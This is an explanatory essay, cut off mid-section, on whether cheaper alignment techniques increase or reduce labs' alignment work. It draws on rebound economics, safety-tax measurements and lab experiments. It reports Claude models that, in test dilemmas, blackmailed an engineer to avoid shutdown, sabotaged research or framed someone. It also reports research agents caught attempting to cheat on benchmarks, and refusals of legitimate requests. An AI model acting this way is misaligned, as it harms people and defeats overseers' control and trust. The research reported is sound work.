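# Does making alignment cheaper increase or reduce how much alignment AI labs do?

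## The question, its terms and three ways to count alignment work

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as labs. Their alignment work includes training a model on human judgements of its answers, testing it for dangerous behaviour before release, and monitoring it once people are using it. This takes money, staff time and compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run models. Much alignment research aims to reduce the amount needed.

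A lab that gains a cheaper alignment technique can do more alignment work for the same money. It can also do the same amount of alignment work and spend the savings on something else, including capability research, which is meant to make models more powerful rather than safer. Or it can treat the added safety as room to build and release a riskier system than it otherwise would. Economists have argued over choices like these since the 1860s, when the subject was coal, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

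### The alignment tax

The extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one is usually called the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The first use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano spoke of the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

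In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Yudkowsky had earlier described the burden of alignment as a delay. He wrote that a careful project has to write extra code, run extra tests and give up the fastest way of doing some things. He expected it to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that had the same ideas and similar computing power but cut every corner.

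The word "tax" can mislead, because much of an alignment tax is not money. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, also includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, and developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without. According to the entry, the truth is probably in between.

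It is hard to know beforehand where in between the real cost lies. The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that developers learn it only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then, because if a system works 99 times in 100, the absence of a disaster does not prove that guarding against the hundredth case was a waste. Before release, though, developers face the chance that a precaution will turn out to be unnecessary, or that a faster rival will get there first.

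Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to get AI developers to pay it. The EA Forum summary of this response includes persuading individual developers and arranging coordination that lets a whole group pay together. In a comment on the slides in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah put part of AI strategy and policy work in this category. The second response is to reduce the tax through technical research. Researchers can make algorithms that are already easy to align competitive with the rest, or find ways to align the algorithms that labs already use. Both approaches aim to make the tax low enough that developers are willing to pay it.

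The second response clearly makes sense for an undecided lab. If the lab would align its model at a cost of 5 but not 10, research that lowers the cost to 5 changes its decision. Most of the difficulty concerns a lab that would have paid 10 anyway. That lab now has 5 left over, and we can't infer from the idea of an alignment tax how it will use the 5.

### Three kinds of tax, and which of them a cheaper technique lowers

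Different kinds of cost also fall for different reasons. Around the start of 2023, while leading OpenAI's safety team, Jan Leike separated performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes in the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses by being aligned. Researchers had usually measured it as a drop in scores on standard tests, but Leike preferred to measure how much extra compute the aligned model needs at each use to match the unaligned model. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do this, it needs twice the compute and the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, with human feedback to follow instructions. On average, human raters significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original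 GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size. Leike noted that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can add a tax when a model refuses a legitimate request.

A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, compute and payment to the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

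A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

"Cheaper alignment" most directly means a lower development tax. A method that replaces paid human raters with automated ones, or finds the same faults with fewer test runs, reduces what the lab pays for each unit of work and often shortens the delay too. Such a method doesn't necessarily lower the performance tax, because a model that refuses legitimate requests will still refuse them if its training cost less. A technique lowers the performance tax only if it makes the finished system better or less expensive to run, for instance by monitoring its answers with a smaller program.

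A lab incurs the development tax largely once, whereas a performance tax recurs with every use and customers notice it. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch suppliers easily. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, although he cautioned that the products differed in other ways too. So even if development cost fell a lot, a lab's main commercial reason for holding back on alignment could remain.

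Another problem, which Leike raised about the nine-months-to-three comparison, is that more capable models will at some point need different alignment techniques, and savings on the old ones will not carry over. A technique can therefore become much cheaper for this year's model while the cost of aligning next year's stays the same or rises.

### Spending, work done and remaining risk

The question in the title is ambiguous until one decides what "how much alignment" counts. There are at least three candidates:

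- *Alignment spending* is the money, compute and staff time that a lab puts into alignment.
- *Alignment work done* is the quantity and thoroughness of the training, testing and monitoring that the lab carries out, whatever it cost.
- *Remaining risk* is the chance of serious harm after the lab has made all its choices, including what to build and what to release.

At a constant price, the first two move together. Once the price changes they can part company, and a small example with made-up numbers is enough to show it. A lab buys 10 units of testing at a price of 1 per unit, so it spends 10. Then the price halves. If the lab goes on buying 10 units it will spend 5, and an accountant who assumes that it will do so expects a saving of 5. The lab may decide otherwise. Economists express the gap between the expected and the actual saving as the *rebound*:

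rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

| Units bought after the price halves | Spending | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 150% |

A lab that buys 15 units has cut its alignment spending by a quarter and raised its alignment work by half. Someone who saw only its budget would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest in safety. Counting units can also mislead, because units of testing are not always alike. Twenty-five cheap automated tests may find less than ten expensive ones run by skilled people, in which case the last row overstates how much the lab has gained.

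To calculate the remaining risk, suppose also that an untested system has a 4 percent chance of causing serious harm and that every 10 units of testing halve that chance. The lab's original 10 units left a risk of 2 percent. If the lab buys 15 units for the same system, the risk falls to about 1.4 percent, and the lab spends less than it did originally. Now suppose instead that the lab buys 20 units and, reassured by the extra testing, releases a more powerful system whose untested risk is 12 percent. The testing reduces that risk to 3 percent. The lab spends the same as it did originally and does twice as much alignment work, but the remaining risk is 50 percent higher. With only 10 units of testing, the more powerful system would have carried a 6 percent risk, and the lab might have held it back.

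### Rebound, backfire and where the savings go

The idea of *rebound* comes from energy economics. UKERC (2007), a report from the UK Energy Research Centre, started from the observation that better energy efficiency usually saves less energy than engineers calculate. One explanation is that people respond by using more heat or travelling further. When the response is so large that total consumption rises, as in the last row of the table, the report calls it *backfire*. Heun and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I*, also use *rebound* for losing part of the expected saving and *backfire* for a rise in total consumption.

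Backfire is also known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer, and called the contrary belief "wholly a confusion of ideas". Efficiency made coal power cheaper, so industry found new uses for it and grew, and the growth in demand more than offset the coal saved in each machine. John Maynard Keynes later found Jevons's case about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001). Most rebounds that economists have measured in modern energy use fall well short of backfire.

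The size of a rebound depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people choose when the price changes by one percent. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) gives two examples from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Jet aircraft made each pilot far more productive, which made flying cheaper. People flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Farm machinery made food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, and the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 40 percent around 1900 to under 2 percent today.

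Alignment could resemble either case. Leike describes a version of the farming case when he discusses using AI systems to do alignment research. He supposes either that each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work or that a fixed amount would solve the problem for good. In the second case, if the total is affordable, he calls lowering the cost "mostly a cost-saving exercise". A lab that wants a fixed quantity of alignment work belongs in the first row of the table, with zero rebound. But Leike also observes that more expensive models justify a larger alignment effort. If so, a lab's alignment work may grow because its models are growing, and it will be hard to distinguish this from a rebound when spending rises after a price fall.

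People who want to save energy regard rebound as a loss and backfire as a policy failure. Someone worried about AI risk, however, would generally welcome a rebound of 150 percent in alignment, because the "lost" saving is money spent on more training, testing and monitoring. That person would worry about *captured savings*, the resources that cheaper alignment frees and the lab spends on something else. In the example, these are 5 when the lab still buys 10 units and 2.5 when it buys 15. Captured savings that go to shareholders or an unrelated product leave the lab's systems no more dangerous than before, but those spent on capability research may help produce a system that needs more alignment work than the last one did.

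The table leaves out two kinds of response. *Crowding out* occurs when one party does less safety work because another does more. If a government institute began running 5 units of tests on a lab's models, the lab might cut its own testing from 10 units to 5, leaving the total at 10. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as the lab did when it released the more powerful system. Economists have built formal models of when risk compensation cancels the benefit of a safety improvement.

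No study found so far directly measures how labs respond when alignment becomes cheaper. Such a study would need data on the price of a given piece of alignment work and how much of it the lab bought, both before and after the change, and on how risky the lab's later systems were. It would also need a comparison with a similar lab that did not have the cheaper technique, because budgets and models grow quickly for other reasons. The available evidence is partial. Experiments on models show how far some costs have fallen, but not how labs responded. Economic models show which responses would follow from which assumptions, and records from industries outside AI show what buyers and drivers did. Labs have made scattered disclosures about compute and spending, and in a few cases a particular safety measure became cheaper and outsiders could see some of what the lab did next.

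## Measurements on models: what alignment costs and how far the cost has fallen

Asking how labs respond to cheaper alignment assumes that alignment is getting cheaper. Researchers have tested this assumption on models since 2021, some by measuring how much ability a model loses through alignment training, and others by measuring how much data, compute and labour the training takes.

### Early measurements and the move to AI feedback

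*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the performance lost to alignment. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell's team tried mild interventions, such as giving a model a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. These interventions worked better on larger models and did not make them less capable.

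Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to favour those that score well, with scores based on human preferences. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by adding more of the ordinary text GPT-3 had learned from to the training, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on a few tests.

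InstructGPT's alignment took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent for the whole development cost also covers staff and raters, so people probably accounted for most of the expense.

AI feedback reduced that part of the cost. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, following a short list of principles, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, although people still rated helpfulness. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google estimated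 that comparing two summaries cost about $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with a language model. Human judges liked the models trained on either kind of rating about equally well.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Cheap safety training can still badly damage a model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which developers teach it to do with extra training on hard problems. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when safety training comes after this reasoning training. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

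They did this with two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a harmful question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning. The team then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions not seen in training.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
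|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight Nvidia H200 chips. In Leike's terms, the development tax was close to zero, but the performance tax was large enough to deter any lab that sells reasoning models.

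The trade-off varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain answers came from another DeepSeek model and so resembled the answers it already gave.

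These figures probably overstate what a careful lab would lose. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. The recipe was also crude, because it mixed no reasoning problems in with the safety examples. OpenAI had mixed ordinary text into InstructGPT's training to limit this kind of loss.

Other groups have tried to reduce the loss by using safety examples with shorter reasoning, or by freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods reduce the loss but that a slight one remains. In November 2026, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposed another method, which rewards a model for safe answers to questions of moderate difficulty.

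### Keeping safety training away from other abilities

One of the more successful methods comes from Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their idea is to allow safety training to change a model only in ways that leave its handling of ordinary tasks alone. A language model consists of layers, and much of a layer's work is to multiply the numbers it receives by a table of weights, *W*. The method works on each such table as follows:

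1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and coding tasks through the original model, and record the numbers that enter the layer. These form the columns of a matrix *K*, and the layer's outputs are *WK*.
2. Define the permitted changes. If a change Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then (*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*, and the layer's outputs on the recorded examples stay the same. Such changes lie in what mathematicians call the null space of *K*.
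3. Find that null space. *K* has a column for every word or word fragment in the examples, which makes it unwieldy, so Niu and colleagues use the much smaller matrix *KK*ᵀ, which has the same null space. They split it into eigenvectors, which are independent directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the ordinary tasks use that direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues close to zero and collect them in a matrix *Û*.
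4. During safety training, multiply every proposed change to the weights by *ÛÛ*ᵀ. This deletes the part of the change that would affect ordinary tasks and keeps the rest.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers and has the weights (3, 5), and ordinary tasks use only the first number. Safety training would change the weights by (−1, 2). The projection turns this change into (0, 2), so the new weights are (3, 7). An ordinary input of (1, 0) still produces 3. An input of (0, 1), which might come from a harmful request, used to produce 5 and now produces 7.

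Reinforcement learning usually protects a model's abilities with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but that penalty also pulls the model back towards its original unsafe answers. Niu and colleagues were able to drop the penalty, which cut the time for each training step by about a fifth. They also needed only 11,000 human-labelled safety examples, 40 percent of a public dataset that the rival methods used in full.

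They tested the method on two small open models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded 13.8 percent of the time before training and 0.5 percent after. On SORRY-Bench, a harder test, the rate fell from 41.9 to 19.5 percent. None of the model's scores on seven tests of general ability fell by even a tenth of a point. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became much safer, and its largest loss was 2.9 points, on following instructions. An older method, SafeRLHF, cut Llama3's score on school mathematics from 75 to 52 percent.

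The method still leaves some trade-off between ability and safety. When Niu and colleagues recorded more ordinary examples in the first step, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because each added example rules out some changes that safety training could have used. They also tested non-reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the loss found by Huang and colleagues the method would prevent.

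### How much data good behaviour takes

Refusing harmful questions is only one part of alignment. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, using tools such as email. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behavior out of its Claude models and how much data each attempt took, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

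| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

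Simply showing the model good conduct in near-copies of the test did little. When the team selected examples with the automated rater from Anthropic's ordinary training, the result was even worse. They concluded that the rater was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. Cheap AI feedback in general has this weakness, since a rater with the wrong standard will apply it to millions of examples.

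The advice dataset did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also seemed to teach something broader. The model trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Training directly on the dilemmas can produce narrower improvements. Anthropic used this method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The blackmail rate alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 look more aligned than it was.

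In other experiments, the team trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories dealt with blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also determine what a model learns from later alignment training. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

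The 28-fold saving is in tokens, which are only part of the cost. Claude wrote the advice examples in several rounds of drafting and revision, and when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1 to 19 percent. They also had to try many datasets before they found this one. But Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5, so the work of finding them is spread over many models, much as Leike's team saved months by reusing data and code. Other labs can copy the published method too, although Kutasov and colleagues warn that it may not work equally well on other labs' models.

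### AI agents as alignment researchers

Searching for a good dataset takes researchers' time, and Anthropic has tried handing that work to its own models. Its first large experiment, from April 2026, addressed how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher, a long-standing alignment problem that people may face when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment used two small open models and scored each training method from 0, if the student did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers.

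Two researchers spent seven days on the best known methods and reached a score of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the training of the test models. The hourly rate somewhat overstates the agents' cost advantage, because they worked several times as many hours as the two people did. The rate is still very low for research, and a lab can run as many agents as it has compute for. Clark reported in *Import AI 454* that the agents' methods did not carry over to production models, so the result was narrower than the score suggests.

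By August 2026 Anthropic had moved on to a broader test, in which Claude agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure one at a time, including deception, flattery of users and violations of privacy. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it, tested the result and tried again. Their methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

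On deception, the agents covered 85 percent of the distance on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, however, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

In another experiment, closer to a lab's real work, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic called Sonnet 5's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

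That is the largest reported fall in the cost of alignment, but there are several reasons to discount it heavily. The figure appears to compare amounts of training data and leave out failed attempts. The production procedure also has to make a model behave well in many situations that the benchmarks don't cover, whereas the agent only had to raise certain scores. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that production models go through. Automated research also requires supervision. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work on the ten failures.

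Still, the labour cost of alignment research has very likely fallen. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the first experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call human researchers the bottleneck in alignment and say they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. A lab in that position could use cheap research labour to pursue more of its ideas, if it chose to spend its compute that way.

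### The same agents speed up capability research

Agents that can run alignment experiments can also run capability experiments. The best evidence on how much they do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

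METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that merges many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

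The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, from Anthropic's released models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

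A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the cost of research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because labs use more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they must be arriving three times as fast. Finding better methods requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments has not sped up, labour must increase ninefold, the square of three.

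With other plausible assumptions, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the present figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. Kwa (2026), also at METR, noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR dispute that inference.

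None of these estimates separates alignment researchers from everyone else. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. It is therefore unclear whether alignment or capability research has become cheaper faster. There is some reason to think it is capability research, because agents do best when they have a score to improve. Capability research has plenty of scores, while some of the most worrying alignment failures have no benchmark. If so, alignment has become cheaper in dollars but more expensive relative to other uses of a lab's agents, and in economic theory this relative price affects how a lab divides its budget.

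### Reaching a test score and aligning a model well enough

All the savings so far are in the cost of reaching a particular score on a particular test, not of aligning a model well enough to rely on it. As Leike warned, they may also fail to carry over to more capable models, and the blackmail results are an example. Kutasov and colleagues trace those results mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations. That was enough when people mostly used models for conversation, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. The old training cost no more than before, but Anthropic now needed new kinds of training as well.

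Capability training can also undo alignment that a lab has already paid for. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers before safety training began. Kutasov and colleagues note that labs are rapidly adding new kinds of capability training, and caution that standard safety data may not keep working as well as it did. If the price of a unit of alignment training falls 28-fold but the next model needs 40 times as many units, the lab's bill rises by more than 40 percent.

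The amount of testing needed grows in a similar way as the stakes rise. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in *n*. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 3 million to rule out one in a million. A rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if the failure is a chatbot being rude, but not if it is sabotage by agents that handle millions of tasks a day. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Automated testing makes 3 million runs conceivable, but it does not supply 3 million realistic situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic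 action on its own.

These experiments also do not cover what a lab pays after release to run classifiers that block misuse and models that monitor its agents. The cost of running the classifiers has been falling. No one has yet estimated the full cost of adequately aligning a leading model, so there is no record of whether it is rising or falling.

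## Economic theory: how a single lab responds to cheaper alignment

If the price of alignment work halves and nothing else about a lab changes, how much alignment work the lab then does depends on how it decides what to buy. Three simple rules it might follow lead to very different amounts.

### Three decision rules

A lab with a *fixed standard* does only the alignment work it needs to meet some requirement. The requirement may come from a regulator, a big customer or the lab's own safety policy. For instance, a model may have to pass certain tests before release. If the price of alignment work halves, the tests stay the same, so the lab does the same work for half the money.

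A lab with a *fixed budget* gives its safety team a set amount of money, staff and compute, and the team does as much as it can with them. If the price of alignment work halves, the lab spends the same and the team does twice as much, provided it has enough useful work left to do. That seems likely at present, given the backlog of research ideas at Anthropic. A law that reserved a minimum share of compute for safety would work similarly. A voluntary budget may last only until the next planning round, when managers notice that last year's results now cost half as much.

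A lab that *maximises profit* buys alignment work until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to the lab. A lower price makes more units worth buying, and how many more depends on how quickly the value of each extra unit falls. For example, the lab will buy many more tests if another hundred would be worth almost as much as the last hundred, but few more, even at half the price, if they would be worth almost nothing.

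| Rule | Alignment work after the price halves | Alignment spending | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Unchanged | Halves | 0% |
| Fixed budget | Doubles | Unchanged | 100% |
| Profit maximisation | Rises | Falls or rises | Depends on how fast returns diminish |

All three rules take the lab's next system as given, so they leave out risk compensation, where cheaper alignment leads the lab to build a more dangerous system. Risk compensation requires a different kind of model.

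### A profit-maximising firm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out the third rule for firms that build products on someone else's language model. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The agency can make such accidents rarer by collecting more examples and training the chatbot further.

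Let *k* be the amount of safety work the firm does. Accidents add *b*/*k*^*β* to the cost of each unit the firm produces, not counting accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Here *b* is the accident cost when *k* is 1, and *β* measures how fast accidents fall as the firm does more work. Each unit of safety work costs *λ*. Finally, *A* is how much profit depends on cost, so it is larger for a larger business. The firm chooses *k* to minimise the sum of its accident losses and its safety spending:

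*Ab*/*k*^*β* + *λk*

At the minimum, one more unit of work saves exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*βbA*/*k*^(1+*β*) = *λ*, and therefore *k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

The exponent on the price *λ* in this formula is −1/(1+*β*), which is the price elasticity of safety work. Spending is *λ* times *k*, so it is proportional to *λ*^(*β*/(1+*β*)).

If *β* is 0.5, the firm has to do four times as much work to halve its accidents. The elasticity is then −2/3, so halving the price raises work by 59 percent and cuts spending by 21 percent. The table shows this for a firm that starts with 100 units of work at a price of 1. In the last row, *A* has also doubled because the firm serves a market twice as large.

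| | Price | Safety work | Safety spending | Losses from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Price halves | 0.5 | 159 | 79 | 159 |
| Price halves and business doubles | 0.5 | 252 | 126 | 252 |

The firm's safety spending always equals *β* times its remaining accident losses, or half of them in this case. So its spending falls along with the price of safety, because fewer accidents remain and the firm has less to gain by preventing them.

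When the business doubles as well, the firm does 152 percent more safety work than at the start and spends 26 percent more on it. Spending rose because the business grew. At the old price, the larger firm would have spent 59 percent more than at the start, so cheaper safety work lowered its spending by 21 percent. An outsider who saw only the price fall and spending rise would probably mistake this for backfire. Accidents are 37 percent rarer per customer, but total losses are 26 percent higher than at the start because the firm has twice as many customers.

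The lab acts more as if it had a fixed budget when *β* is lower, and more as if it had a fixed standard when *β* is higher. With *β* at 0.1, halving the price raises work by 88 percent and lowers spending by 6 percent. With *β* at 2, it raises work by 26 percent and lowers spending by 37 percent.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as the training data grows. No one has measured such a relationship for catastrophes. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so a profit-maximising lab would ignore most of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone. If the formula did hold for such harm, and the lab counted only a tenth of it, the lab would do 22 percent of the alignment work that would be best for society. Halving the price of alignment would still raise the lab's work by 59 percent, but from a level far too low.

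The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so it leaves out the performance tax, which Leike thought might matter most in a competitive market.

### How the shape of the returns affects spending

In Tsoy's formula, *β* is positive, so the elasticity lies between 0 and −1 and backfire cannot happen unless the business grows. This result follows from the choice of curve. Energy economists have had the same problem. *Fuel conserving (and using) production functions* (Saunders, 2008) compared eight formulas that researchers use, or might use, to study how efficiency affects energy consumption, and showed that the choice of formula can inadvertently determine the result.

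Part of Tsoy's result holds whenever each extra unit of safety work prevents less harm than the one before. Under that condition, a lower price for safety work never leads the firm to want less protection, though its spending on safety may rise or fall.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a different curve and does include catastrophe. In its model, a whole society chooses how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. Some of the risk is unavoidable, and each additional unit of spending removes the same fraction of the avoidable risk that remains. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is low enough and the available methods are ineffective enough,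 the best policy is to spend nothing.

The imaginary lab that halved its chance of causing serious harm with every 10 units of testing had a curve of this kind. Suppose it weighs the price of testing against a fixed loss if the harm occurs. It tests until the next unit is worth no more than its price. If the price halves, it continues until the next unit is worth half as much as before, which always takes 10 more units.

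| Units before the price halves | Units after | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | +50% |
| 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 30 | 40 | −33% |

With this curve, a lab that did little testing now spends more on it in total (backfire), while a lab that did a lot spends less. Both labs halve their remaining risk. A third lab, which did no testing because even the first unit wasn't worth the price, may now start. If alignment works like this, lower prices raise spending most at the labs that have done the least alignment work.

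It is unclear which curve is closer to the truth. The statistical rule that *n* tests with no failures imply a failure rate of at most about 3 in *n* has Tsoy's shape with *β* equal to 1. At half the price, a firm on that curve would do 41 percent more testing and spend 29 percent less. But the rule describes the failure rate a tester can rule out, and the harm a lab prevents may follow a different curve.

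### When the lab's customers also do safety work

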